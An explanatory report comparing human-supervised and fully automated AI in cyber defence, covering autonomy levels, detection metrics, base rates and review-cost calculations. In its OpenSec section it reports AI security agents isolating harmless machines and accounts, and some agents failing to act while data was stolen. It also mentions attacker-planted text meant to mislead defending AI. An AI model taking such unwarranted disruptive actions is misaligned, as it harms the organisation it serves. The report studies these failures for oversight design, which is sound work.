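# Human-supervised versus fully automated AI in cyber defence: how the two are compared and what the comparisons show

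## Cyber defence work and the roles people play in it

Cyber defence protects an organisation's computers, accounts and data from people who try to break into them. Large organisations give the daily work to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their systems for attacks and responds to the ones it finds. Software has long done much of the watching, and AI systems can now also analyse the evidence, decide whether an attack is under way, and cut a computer off from the network. An organisation that installs such a system has to decide whether a person must approve its actions or it can act alone. Comparing the two options is difficult, partly because "human-supervised" describes several quite different systems.

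### One alert, from detection to recovery

In an invented example, a laptop in an accounts department runs a script at 02:14 on a Sunday. The script downloads a program, which starts trying the owner's password on one file server after another.

**Detection.** A monitoring tool on the laptop matches this behaviour against known patterns and raises an alert, a notice of a possible attack. A central log system collects the alert along with those from firewalls, mail filters and other tools. All of this happens at 02:14 without a human decision, though someone decided earlier how suspicious an event must look before the tool raises an alert.

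**Triage.** A person or an automated system now has to decide whether the alert is a real attack or can be closed. This can be hard to tell, because the IT department may use a similar script to install software at weekends. In the staffing model described in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025), the most junior analysts, known as Tier 1, do this job. The paper cites a global study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 374 hours, or 47 eight-hour shifts, every day. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a similar result from a Dropzone AI survey, which found that teams never investigate 55% of alerts, though Dropzone sells AI to SOCs and so has an interest in that number.

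**Investigation.** If the alert isn't dismissed during triage, a more experienced (Tier 2) analyst works out what happened, including where the program came from, whether the password worked anywhere, and which other machines show the same traces. AI can collect the logs and reconstruct the attacker's path. The analyst often contributes local knowledge, such as knowing that the "attacker" is an administrator doing maintenance.

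**Containment** stops the attack from spreading. In this example, the defender isolates the laptop from the network and disables its owner's account. Many SOCs write such steps into playbooks, which are scripted responses that software can run on command. Containment is the first stage at which a mistake can disrupt the organisation, because the defender is switching off its own equipment.

**Recovery.** Staff wipe and rebuild the laptop, reset the password, restore any damaged files and reconnect the machine. AI can plan and trigger much of this. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) advises human approval for destructive or irreversible changes at this stage, such as system restoration and data rollback.

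Either a person or an AI can therefore decide each of five things: what raises an alert, whether to close it, how far the attack has reached, what to shut off, and when to turn it back on. Debate about supervision concentrates on what to shut off, but closing an alert is also a decision. If the AI closes the 02:14 alert as routine maintenance, no analyst receives a request to approve containment, so even a strict approval rule does not protect the file servers.

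### The same alert under three arrangements

In **fully automated defence**, the AI decides and acts with no person involved before the action takes effect. For example, it might classify an alert, isolate a laptop and disable the owner's account within seconds, with the owner finding out only afterwards.

In **human-in-the-loop** defence, a person must approve the action before it happens. The AI does the same analysis and prepares the same isolation, then asks the analyst on call for approval. Until the analyst answers, the laptop stays on the network and the program keeps trying passwords. The delay gives the analyst a chance to catch a mistake, provided they check the AI's answer and don't just accept it (automation bias).

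In **human-on-the-loop** defence, the AI isolates the laptop at once while an analyst watches. The analyst can reverse the isolation or halt the AI before it moves on to the file servers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on AI agents in August 2026. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the advice calls for named responsibility, real-time monitoring and the ability to stop an agent immediately.

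On-the-loop defence and fully automated defence are identical for the first few seconds. After that, they differ only if somebody is watching. If no analyst is on shift overnight, an on-the-loop system is in practice fully automated until morning.

Both of the "loop" arrangements are forms of **supervised defence**, in which the AI does part of the work and a person can approve, change or stop its actions. In practice, organisations supervise in at least three ways:

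- A person approves every action. The analyst on call answers for the laptop, and for every other laptop that night.
- A person approves only risky actions. The AI isolates ordinary machines by itself but asks before it touches an important server.
- A person reviews afterwards. The AI acts within limits that people set in advance, and an analyst goes through its decisions later and undoes the bad ones.

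The middle option depends on which actions need human approval, and official advice leaves room for disagreement. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human-in-the-loop approval for "high impact or state-changing actions", and would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. Isolating a laptop changes its state, but it is also narrow in scope and easy to preapprove and reverse. Two organisations following this guidance could therefore disagree on whether the 02:14 isolation needs human approval.

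### Levels of autonomy

Mohsin and colleagues use five levels instead of a choice between "supervised" and "automated". They adapted the levels from the scale that car makers use for self-driving. The table applies them to the laptop.

| Level | Division of work in Mohsin and colleagues' scale | The 02:14 alert | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts do everything by hand | An analyst reads the logs and isolates the laptop | People alone |
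| 1 | AI scores alerts and recommends steps | AI ranks the alert as severe; an analyst decides | Human-in-the-loop |
| 2 | AI runs routine steps and waits for approval on critical ones | AI isolates the laptop, but would ask before isolating a critical server | Human-in-the-loop for risky actions |
| 3 | AI acts by itself; analysts supervise and handle exceptions | AI isolates the laptop and an analyst can step in | Human-on-the-loop |
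| 4 | AI runs the whole response; people audit and set policy | AI isolates and restores the laptop, then writes the report | Fully automated, with later audit |

The labels for human roles can be unreliable. Mohsin and colleagues label Level 3 "Human-in-the-Loop" but then describe an analyst who is on the loop. Elsewhere they also place Level 2 on the loop, although its critical actions wait for approval. Anyone comparing studies therefore has to read what the person could actually do, and when.

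They also offer a formula for how much autonomy (A) a task should get, given its complexity (C), its risk (R) and the analysts' trust in the system (T), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

The two λ terms are weights between 0 and 1, and human involvement is H = 1 − A. If both weights are 0.5, the laptop alert has complexity 0.4 and risk 0.6, and trust is 0.7, then A = 1 − (0.2 + 0.3)(0.3) = 0.85. This falls in the gap between Level 3 (roughly 0.7 to 0.8) and Level 4 (0.9 to 1.0). If the same alert came from the organisation's most important server and risk rose to its maximum of 1, autonomy would drop only to 0.79, which is Level 3, where the AI acts first. Yet in the paper's own example of Level 2, the AI waits for approval before it isolates a critical server. With full trust (T = 1), risk drops out of the formula. If both weights are large, A can also fall below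 zero.

The formula is best read as a rough guide to the direction of each factor's effect. The levels are more useful, as a vocabulary, but neither they nor the formula are evidence about which arrangement stops more attacks.

### How much autonomy published systems have

Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers on AI agents, meaning systems in which a language model plans, uses tools and acts on the results. They sorted the security systems they found into four levels, numbered differently from the scale above. Level 0 systems only give recommendations, Level 1 systems assist a human operator, Level 2 systems carry out parts of a workflow but need approval at critical points, and Level 3 systems work from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

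Of 47 systems built for attack-type work such as penetration testing, 39 (83%) were at Level 3, compared with 5 of 35 defensive systems (14%). Shahriar and colleagues count every system below Level 3 as keeping some form of approval gate, so by their count 17.0% of offensive systems and 85.7% of defensive ones keep one.

That second pair of figures overstates how many defensive systems have an approval step in the usual sense. Of the 30 defensive systems below Level 3, 5 only give advice, so there is no action to approve, and 15 assist an operator who is doing the work. The other 10 are at Level 2, the only level whose definition includes approval at critical points. Counting only Level 2 systems narrows the gap to 10 of 35 defensive systems (29%) against 5 of 47 offensive ones (11%).

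This literature also has little on containment. Shahriar and colleagues found 27 papers on detection and only 6 on response, and they attribute the rarity of fully autonomous response to the operational damage that quarantining a machine can do. Even the system they name as a rare defensive example at Level 3 works on threat intelligence, which means reading and sorting reports about attackers, so it does not isolate machines.

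They interpret the pattern mainly as a deliberate choice by developers to manage risk. That is plausible, but a count of designs can't show whether developers avoided full automation out of caution or because they couldn't build it, and research prototypes are a poor guide to what companies run. The count does show that anyone who wants to test fully automated defence has few published systems to work with.

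### The dispute over approval

The argument for removing the approval step is that it takes too long. David Geer, a technology journalist, makes this argument in *The Intent Architect* (2026), an opinion essay that took second place in a writing award run by AFCEA, the armed forces communications association. Geer writes that most SOCs still require a manual check before isolating a server, and that a 20-minute approval window is long enough to lose the network to an automated attacker. He proposes that commanders set the intent in advance, for example to keep core services up 99.9% of the time and instantly isolate any machine that shows unauthorised movement through the network. The AI would then act, and people would review its decisions afterwards.

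Geer gives no measurement to support the 20-minute figure and uses it for two different delays. It is first the time a person takes to approve an action, but in the worked scenario it is the time an overloaded analyst takes to triage the alert. An AI that did the triage and investigation and then asked a person one yes-or-no question might remove most of the triage delay while keeping the human approval. The advance instructions can also conflict, since isolating the wrong machine can cause a missed uptime target, so somebody has to decide beforehand which goal takes priority.

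Steve Durbin of the Information Security Forum, a membership body for security professionals, takes the other side in another opinion piece, *Why We Can't Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense* (Durbin, 2026). Durbin worries that a fully autonomous system takes in data, decides, and feeds its own output into the next decision, so an early error carries forward with nobody placed to notice. Few organisations can vouch for their data from end to end, and models drift. Durbin wants human-in-the-loop to be the default for any AI that can act on an organisation's systems.

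Durbin also concedes that automated containment can save an organisation in the first seconds of an attack, so long as the system hands over to people once its confidence drops or the stakes rise. The two essays are therefore closer than their titles suggest, and Geer and Durbin would probably both let the AI isolate the accounts laptop. They disagree about cases no rule covers, where Geer would let the AI act within its general instructions and Durbin would have it consult a person.

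A third argument holds that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, because defenders work under different conditions from attackers. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made this argument in a September 2026 blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, 2026). The post too offers argument, though from a senior official. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the steps. An attacker's exploit either works or doesn't, and automated tools do well with such clear signals of success, which defenders often lack. An attacker's failed attempt may also have no consequences, while a defender acts on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent.

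The missing success signal is one of the weaker parts of this argument because it affects the analyst too, who approves the isolation of the laptop and may never learn whether the program was harmless. It is a reason to distrust the AI's judgement, but not yet a reason to think the person's is better. The need for someone to answer for the action is a stronger part. Even if an AI acting alone made fewer mistakes, a board might still insist on having someone to hold responsible. Experiments can test the claims about speed and error, but no result on accuracy could show that the board was wrong.

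Chismon does not rule out automation, but suggests judging each use by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By most of these criteria, isolating the accounts laptop is a good candidate for automation, because it affects one machine and an analyst can undo it in minutes. Isolating the server that runs payroll is a poor one, especially at the end of the month. The NCSC is developing its own automated defence under a programme that NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes as building "agentic detection, analysis and response". It considers such defence not yet ready to rely on, and Chismon acknowledges that the problem of making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is still unsolved.

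### Three arms

Researchers test claims like these by comparing results under different conditions, each called an **arm** of the study. The three arms that matter for cyber defence are people alone, people with AI, and AI alone.

Choosing between supervised and fully automated defence requires comparing people working with AI against AI alone. Many studies only compare people alone with people working with AI, which is the natural design for testing whether an AI tool helps analysts but can't show whether the analysts improve on what the AI would achieve by itself. Suppose people alone catch 60 of 100 real attacks (a recall of 60%) and people with AI catch 80, so the tool helped. The people added ten detections if the same AI would have caught 70 by itself, but lost ten if it would have caught 90. The published result would be the same in both cases, so an organisation deciding whether to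 keep its approval step also needs to know how the AI performs alone.

The third arm, "people with AI", is also not enough by itself, because it might mean an analyst who approves every isolation, one who sees only the risky ones, or one who reads a log the next morning. The same AI could produce different results in each case.

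## Measuring response success and false alarms

Comparing these arms starts with counting what each one got right and wrong. When a person or an AI judges an alert, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Defender treats it as an attack | Defender closes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Real attack** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN): a missed attack |
| **Harmless** | False positive (FP): a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

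Researchers combine these four counts into a few standard measures. The next table gives them for AIDA, a triage system in which one AI agent proposes a verdict on an alert, a second challenges it, and a third decides whether to close the alert or pass it to an analyst. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested AIDA on 1,247 alerts from the recorded logs of a four-day attack scenario. The attack caused 225 of the alerts, and the other 1,022 were harmless. AIDA passed on 218 of the attack alerts and 12 of the harmless ones.

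| Measure | Formula | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 218 / 225 = 96.9% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 218 / 230 = 94.8% |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 12 / 1,022 = 1.2% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.958 |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all alerts | 225 / 1,247 = 18.0% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that drops sharply if either is low. A system with 100% recall and 1% precision has an F1 of 0.02, whereas the ordinary average of the two would be about 0.5.

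Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is less useful because closing every alert in this test would be 82% accurate and miss the whole attack. It would also send analysts no work, so a light workload isn't a sign of quality either. Tsegai and colleagues tried one method that ran an AI three times on each alert and took the majority verdict. It sent analysts only 8.5% of the alerts, the smallest share of any method in the study, but closed 54% of the attack alerts.

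Recall also counts every attack alert equally. The attacker's early scans of a website produced 220 of the 225 alerts. AIDA caught nearly all of those but missed one of the two alerts raised when the attacker gained administrator rights. Most defenders would care more about those two than about the 220 from the scans, but two alerts are too few to judge by.

### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

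Suppose a detector examines 100,000 alerts in a day, and 10 of them come from real attacks, a base rate of 0.01%. The detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

- It catches 9 of the 10 attack alerts.
- It also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless alerts, which is about 1,000.
- Its precision is therefore 9 / 1,009, or 0.9%. More than 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

With recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, the general formula is:

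precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Catching all ten attack alerts would raise precision only to 1.0%. For even half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless alerts.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisited it and found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions as low as 1 in 1,000. The 1% in the example is therefore realistic.

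The base rate is also realistic for at least one organisation. Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing centre in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. The SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% were linked to a successful attack. The centre runs an unusually open research network, so a bank's figure might be quite different.

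AIDA's 94.8% precision depends partly on the high base rate in its test, where 18% of alerts came from an attack. With the same recall and false-alarm rate at a base rate of 0.01%, its precision would be about 0.8%. This estimate assumes that the false-alarm rate would be the same at another organisation, which it may not be. In a second scenario with a base rate of 5.9%, AIDA wrongly escalated only about 0.6% of harmless alerts and had a precision of 90.5%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall, but warns that both can mislead when a test contains an inflated share of attacks.

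The base rate also depends on what counts as an attack. In Yang and colleagues' data, at least 27% of alerts came from failed attempts, such as unsuccessful password guessing. If those count as attacks, the base rate is 27%, and a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate has a precision of 97%. If only successful attacks count, a detector with the same rates has a precision of 0.9%.

Recall has a similar problem with its denominator. Triage studies usually measure the share of attack *alerts* that a system catches, which leaves out attacks that never raised an alert. The network alerts could not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks in Yang and colleagues' alert period, so even perfect triage of those alerts would have caught at most 7.

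How much a false alarm matters depends on the action it triggers. In triage, the example detector is useful despite its 0.9% precision, because it cuts 100,000 alerts to about 1,000. If the same detector isolated computers automatically, it would wrongly cut off up to 1,000 machines a day.

Some scoring systems assume that the AI is used for triage. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security incidents, uses a version of F1 that replaces precision with the share of harmless alerts the agent correctly dismisses. It gives recall nine times the weight of that share, partly because a false alarm "causes no direct security harm". It estimates that Tier 2 analysts catch 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of harmless alerts, for a score of about 0.86. An AI that caught every attack but raised a false alarm on 60% of harmless alerts would score 0.87 and beat the analysts.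 That result might be fair if a person then checks each alarm, but it would be dangerous for an AI that acts alone.

### Four meanings of success

A correct verdict is only the first of several things that studies call success. For the laptop that ran a suspicious script at 02:14, there are at least four:

1. **A correct verdict.** The defender recognises the script as an attack.
2. **An action taken.** The defender isolates a machine or disables an account, though perhaps the wrong one.
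3. **An attack stopped.** The program can no longer reach the file servers.
4. **An attack stopped with services still running.** The program is cut off, and everyone else can still work.

Disconnecting the whole office from the network would disrupt the attacker but would also leave staff without a working network. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, notes that some simulations therefore score a defender on both disrupting the attacker and keeping the network working.

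The choice between these meanings can change a study's conclusion. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI is better at attacking or defending. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team ran one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to break into its opponent's. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The matches produced 46 team results.

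| What counts as success | Teams that succeeded | Rate | p-value against attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: break into the other machine | 13 of 46 | 28.3% | – |
| Defence: fix at least one vulnerability | 25 of 46 | 54.3% | 0.019 |
| Defence: fix one and keep services fully available | 11 of 46 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Defence: fix one, keep services up and suffer no break-in | 7 of 46 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

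The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if attack and defence had the same success rate. Under the first definition of defence, defenders lead by 26 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance. When defence also requires services to stay up, attackers lead by 4 points, which could easily be chance. But with only 46 results, the data are consistent with anything from a 14-point lead for defence to a 22-point lead for attack, so they don't show that the two are equal.

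Balassone and colleagues also tightened the definition of success only for defenders. An attack still counted as successful if it gained any access, and only one of the 46 teams took full control of its opponent's machine. If the study had required full control, defence would have had the higher success rate even under the strictest definition of defensive success.

In the match-by-match results, besides the 7 teams that met the strictest definition, 11 teams kept full service and suffered no break-in even though they fixed nothing. An organisation would be happy with either outcome, at least for those 15 minutes, but the study counts the 11 as defensive failures because their agents made no repair. Some of the 11 probably avoided harm because they were lucky in their opponents.

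Repairs may also have caused some of the outages. Of the 25 teams that fixed something, 14 lost points for availability, compared with 7 of the 21 that fixed nothing. Balassone and colleagues saw defending agents change settings that had nothing wrong with them, such as those for remote login. The machines differed between matches, so this is weak evidence that repairs caused the outages. People also had to redirect the agents at times, so the "AI alone" arm was not fully automated.

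### Judging well and acting well

An AI can recognise an attack and still respond badly. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) presents a simulator built to measure the gap between recognition and response. In each episode, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches sensitive data and tries to copy it out. The attacker keeps advancing while the defending AI investigates. The AI has 15 steps, in which it can read logs, emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block a web domain, reset a user's account or submit a final report. Some of the evidence contains text that the attacker planted to mislead the AI.

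Barnes scores containment by what the AI does. Writing "isolate this machine" in the report earns nothing unless the AI also isolates it.

Barnes (2026), in *frontier security agents lack restraint*, gives results for eight models from February 2026, with 40 episodes each. According to Barnes, every model identified the real threat when it acted. Most also contained something harmless:

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a harmless target contained | Share of the episodes in which it acted | Average step of first containment |
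|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 33 of 40 (82.5%) | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 26 of 37 (70%) | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 24 of 39 (62%) | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 23 of 30 (77%) | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 18 of 25 (72%) | 10.6 |
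| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 18 of 21 (86%) | 10.6 |

Developers have released newer models since, and these rates may not apply to them. The exact figures also vary for the same models. A preprint from early February reported rates of 72% to 97% in the third column for four of them (GPT-5.2, Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2). Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of the four in both sets of figures.

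The third column, which Barnes calls a "false positive rate", is the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment, however many harmless machines and accounts the AI left alone. This differs from the false-alarm rate defined above. Every episode contains a real attack, so the results can't show how often these models would isolate a computer when there is no attack.

The figures also don't support Barnes's claim that an agent with GPT-5.2's rate creates more incidents than it resolves. GPT-5.2 made 0.45 wrong containments for every correct one. It usually contained the right target but often contained a wrong one as well, which can still be serious if the wrong one is an important system such as the payroll server.

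Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 contained harmless targets least often, in 45% of episodes, in large part because they sometimes took no containment action. Sonnet 4.5 took none in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the final stage, copying out data, in all 15. In the episodes where Kimi K2.5 did act, it contained a harmless target 86% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.2. Barnes deducts points for wrong containment but not for missed containment, so the overall score doesn't reflect these failures to act.

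Barnes attributes the mistakes to models acting before they have investigated enough. GPT-5.2 fits this explanation, since it first acted around step 4 and only 37.5% of its containment actions followed a check of trusted evidence about the target. But GPT-5.2 Codex acted almost as early and made fewer mistakes. Waiting longer does not seem to be enough to prevent mistakes, since Sonnet 4.6 waited until about step 10, checked first more often than any other model, and still contained something harmless in 37 of 40 episodes.

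*SecRespond* (2026) later tested 23 models on cleaning up after a break-in. The models reliably found the problems that alerts pointed to but struggled to find others and to repair everything.

These results are a reason for caution about letting such models act alone. They do not show that supervision works better, because OpenSec did not test human analysts. An analyst working under the same 15-step limit might also isolate the wrong machine, and might approve the AI's mistakes.

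### Recall within a false-alarm budget

Most detectors give each alert a score, and the organisation sets a threshold above which it responds. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The balance the organisation chooses is the detector's operating point, and two detectors are hard to compare if they run at very different operating points.

One way to compare detectors is to set a limit on the number of false alarms a team can tolerate each day and count how many attacks each detector finds within that limit. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, sorts a detector's alerts from the highest score to the lowest, then goes down the list and counts the attacks found before the false alarms exceed the limit.

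Canale tested it on a simulated company with 200 employees. Signature rules, which match events against known patterns of attack, found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, those would take about 48 eight-hour shifts to read. When limited to 100 false alarms, about as many as one analyst could read in a shift, the same rules found 1% of attacks. A signature either matches or it doesn't, so it offers little help in ranking real attacks above false alarms.

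Both figures are correct. A team of one analyst should care about the 1%, because it would never get through the rest of the list. A fully automated system could process all 4,640 false alarms quickly, so reading time does not limit it. Its budget has to be the number of wrongful actions the organisation will accept, which is probably well below 100. In Canale's own trial of automatic containment, which also counted wrongful actions, 2 of the 16 actions a day hit harmless activity.

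The method has two weaknesses. Canale finds the threshold with the answers already known, whereas a real team has to set it in advance. When Canale fixed thresholds beforehand for a budget of ten, the better detectors kept most of their recall but went over budget in 2 to 4 of 7 test runs. The simulation also contained about 35 attacks a day, far more than a company of 200 people would normally face.

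Canale also counts attacks separately from alerts, which matters because one attack can set off many alerts. In one set of tests, an AI closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but every attack still had another alert open for analysts to see. Counting only wrongly closed alerts would have made this look like a serious failure. In a second set, four attacks were left with no open alerts.

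### What each measure hides

Supervised and automated systems can have the same score for different reasons. The table lists what to check before comparing them.

| Measure | What it can hide in this comparison |
|---|---|
| Recall | Whether it describes the AI's recommendation or the final outcome. An alert that the AI flags correctly and no analyst opens may still count as a catch. |
| Precision | Which alerts each arm received. People often see a queue that an AI has already filtered, where attacks are more common, so their precision looks better than that of an AI working on every alert. |
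| False-alarm rate | The cost of each mistake. In a supervised system it may be a few minutes of an analyst's time; in an automated one it may be an isolated server. |
| F1 | The mix of misses and false alarms, and so which kind of mistake the system makes. |
| Containment rate | Harmless targets that the defender contained along with the real one. |
| Service availability | A defender that did nothing, or an analyst who refused every request, while the attacker stayed inside. |
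| Recall within a budget | What the budget is made of: alerts to read for people, wrongful actions for an AI acting alone. |

Choosing a setting by F1 can even lead to the wrong choice. Suppose 100 attacks occur, and an AI can run at either of two settings. The aggressive one catches 90 attacks with 60 false alarms, for a recall of 90% and a precision of 60%. The cautious one catches 60 attacks with about 7 false alarms, for a recall of 60% and a precision of about 90%. Both have an F1 of 0.72. If an analyst must approve each action, the aggressive setting may well be better, because the analyst can refuse many of the 60 wrong requests. Without an analyst, all 60 become wrongful actions, and the cautious setting might be the only acceptable choice. A study that uses the same setting in both arms may therefore test one of them at a setting no sensible organisation would use.

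## How a human review step changes the results: a calculation

Adding a human reviewer changes both detection and false alarms, as a short calculation shows. In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) model a security operations centre (SOC) where an AI flags suspicious events and an analyst checks some of the flags before the centre acts on them. They chose illustrative values for every parameter instead of measuring them, so the results follow from the model's assumptions and don't predict how a real SOC would perform.

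### The review model

Their imaginary system has three detectors, which watch the network, the individual computers and the industrial control equipment. The system flags an event if any of the three does. Each detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so if they err independently, the chance that at least one flags a harmless event is 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143. The model has five quantities:

- P_D = 0.984 is the share of attacks that the AI flags.
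- P_F = 0.143 is the share of harmless events that the AI flags.
- p is the share of flagged alerts that the analyst reviews, picked at random.
- d = 0.90 is the share of real attacks that the analyst confirms on review.
- f = 0.05 is the share of false alarms that the analyst wrongly confirms on review.

The SOC acts on every alert the analyst confirms. It also acts, automatically, on every flagged alert that nobody reviews. This gives:

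detection = P_D[pd + (1 − p)]

false alarms = P_F[pf + (1 − p)]

| Share of flagged alerts reviewed | Detection | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.143 |
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| All | 0.885 | 0.007 |

Full review cuts false alarms to a twentieth, but it also loses a tenth of the detections. Aljumaily and colleagues correctly conclude that full review is not the best choice for detection. They also conclude that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all, but this does not follow. The first equation can be written as P_D[1 − p(1 − d)], which is a straight line in p. Each additional review lowers detection by the same amount, so detection is highest with no review. If every miss and every false alarm causes a fixed loss, the total loss is also a straight line in p, so it is lowest with either no review or full review. For partial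 review to be best, the model would need something the equations leave out, such as an analyst who makes more mistakes as the queue grows.

### A reviewer who can only veto

Detection falls because of how the calculation is set up, so the fall is not evidence about analysts. The analyst sees only the alerts that the AI flagged and can only confirm or reject them. An attack that the AI closed never reaches the analyst, so even a perfect analyst (d = 1) would leave detection at 0.984.

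Medical statisticians call this arrangement the AND rule, under which a patient counts as ill only if two tests are both positive. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, point out that the AND rule cannot raise sensitivity (recall) above that of a single test.

Some security products work this way. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft agent that closes the reported emails it classifies as harmless and leaves analysts only the ones it classifies as malicious.

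### Letting the reviewer reopen closed alerts

Suppose the analyst also checks a share q of the events that the AI closed, catches a share g of the attacks among them, and wrongly flags a share h of the harmless ones. Then:

detection = P_D[1 − p(1 − d)] + (1 − P_D)qg

false alarms = P_F[1 − p(1 − f)] + (1 − P_F)qh

Detection rises above the AI's own level only if the attacks the analyst recovers outnumber the ones the analyst wrongly rejects:

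(1 − P_D)qg > P_D p(1 − d)

With the paper's numbers and full review, the right-hand side is 0.098. The left-hand side can't exceed 0.016, because the AI misses only 1.6% of attacks. Even an analyst who found every missed attack would not make up for the wrong rejections.

If the AI were weaker and caught only 70% of attacks, however, the same analyst would wrongly reject 7% of all attacks but could recover up to 30%. With g = 0.90, detection would rise from 0.70 to 0.90. This equals the analyst's own detection rate because, when one person reviews everything, has the final word and is equally accurate on flagged and closed alerts, the AI's verdicts don't affect the outcome. Full two-way review therefore improves detection only if the analyst detects more attacks than the AI does.

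Another option is to let the analyst add detections but not remove any, which corresponds to the OR rule in medicine. In the paper's example, with g = 0.90 and h = 0.05, this would raise detection from 0.984 to 0.998 and the false-alarm rate from 0.143 to 0.186. The analyst would also have to read the events the AI closes. If 2% of events are attacks, that is about 840 of every 1,000 events, and only one in about 2,600 of those closed events is an attack.

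### What a missed attack has to cost

Whether the veto is worth having depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Researchers in this field have long weighed the two. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) traces a cost measure for intrusion detection to Gaffney and Ulvila in 2001.

Aljumaily and colleagues set the base rate at 2%, so 1,000 events contain 20 attacks and 980 harmless events. Compared with no review, full review:

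- loses 20 × 0.984 × 0.10 = about 2 detections
- avoids 980 × 0.143 × 0.95 = about 133 false alarms

Dividing the unrounded figures gives 68. Full review pays only if a miss costs less than about 68 false alarms. The general formula, with b for the base rate, is:

break-even ratio = (1 − b)P_F(1 − f) / [bP_D(1 − d)]

The ratio is the same whether people review a quarter of the alerts or all of them, because the share reviewed cancels out. If a false alarm leaves someone without a laptop for an hour, the veto is worth keeping only if a missed attack causes less than about 68 hours of lost work.

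The case for human review is stronger when attacks are rarer. At a base rate of 0.1%, 10,000 events contain 10 attacks. Full review then loses about one detection but avoids about 1,357 false alarms, and the break-even ratio rises to about 1,380.

A test on recorded data shows the same effect. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) ran a security filter on 5,000 requests, many of which carried hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system. A second AI reviewed the doubtful requests but could not clear them. If it had been able to, it would have removed 57 false alarms and added 33 misses, which gives a break-even ratio of 1.7 false alarms removed per added miss. About 70% of the test requests were malicious. If only 2% had been, the same error rates would give a ratio of about 190.

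These ratios leave out the time analysts spend reading alerts. Full review in the 2% example means reading about 160 alerts per 1,000 events. If reading an alert takes five minutes and a false alarm takes up an hour, the reading takes as much time as 13 false alarms, and the break-even ratio falls from 68 to 61. If reading an alert costs more than about 83% of what a false alarm costs, veto-only review is never worthwhile.

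Expensive misses make this kind of review look worse only because the reviewer can't catch them. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental monitoring study, gave the AI's uncertain cases to a simulated reviewer to decide. Review cost slightly more than automation when a miss cost 5 units, but 78% less when a miss cost 100.

### Raising the AI's threshold instead

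The comparison so far has used a single threshold for the AI, which produces 143 false alarms for every 1,000 harmless events. An organisation that let the AI act alone would raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms without an analyst. A fairer comparison would measure how many attacks the AI alone catches when its threshold is set to produce 7 false alarms per 1,000 harmless events, the rate that full review achieves.

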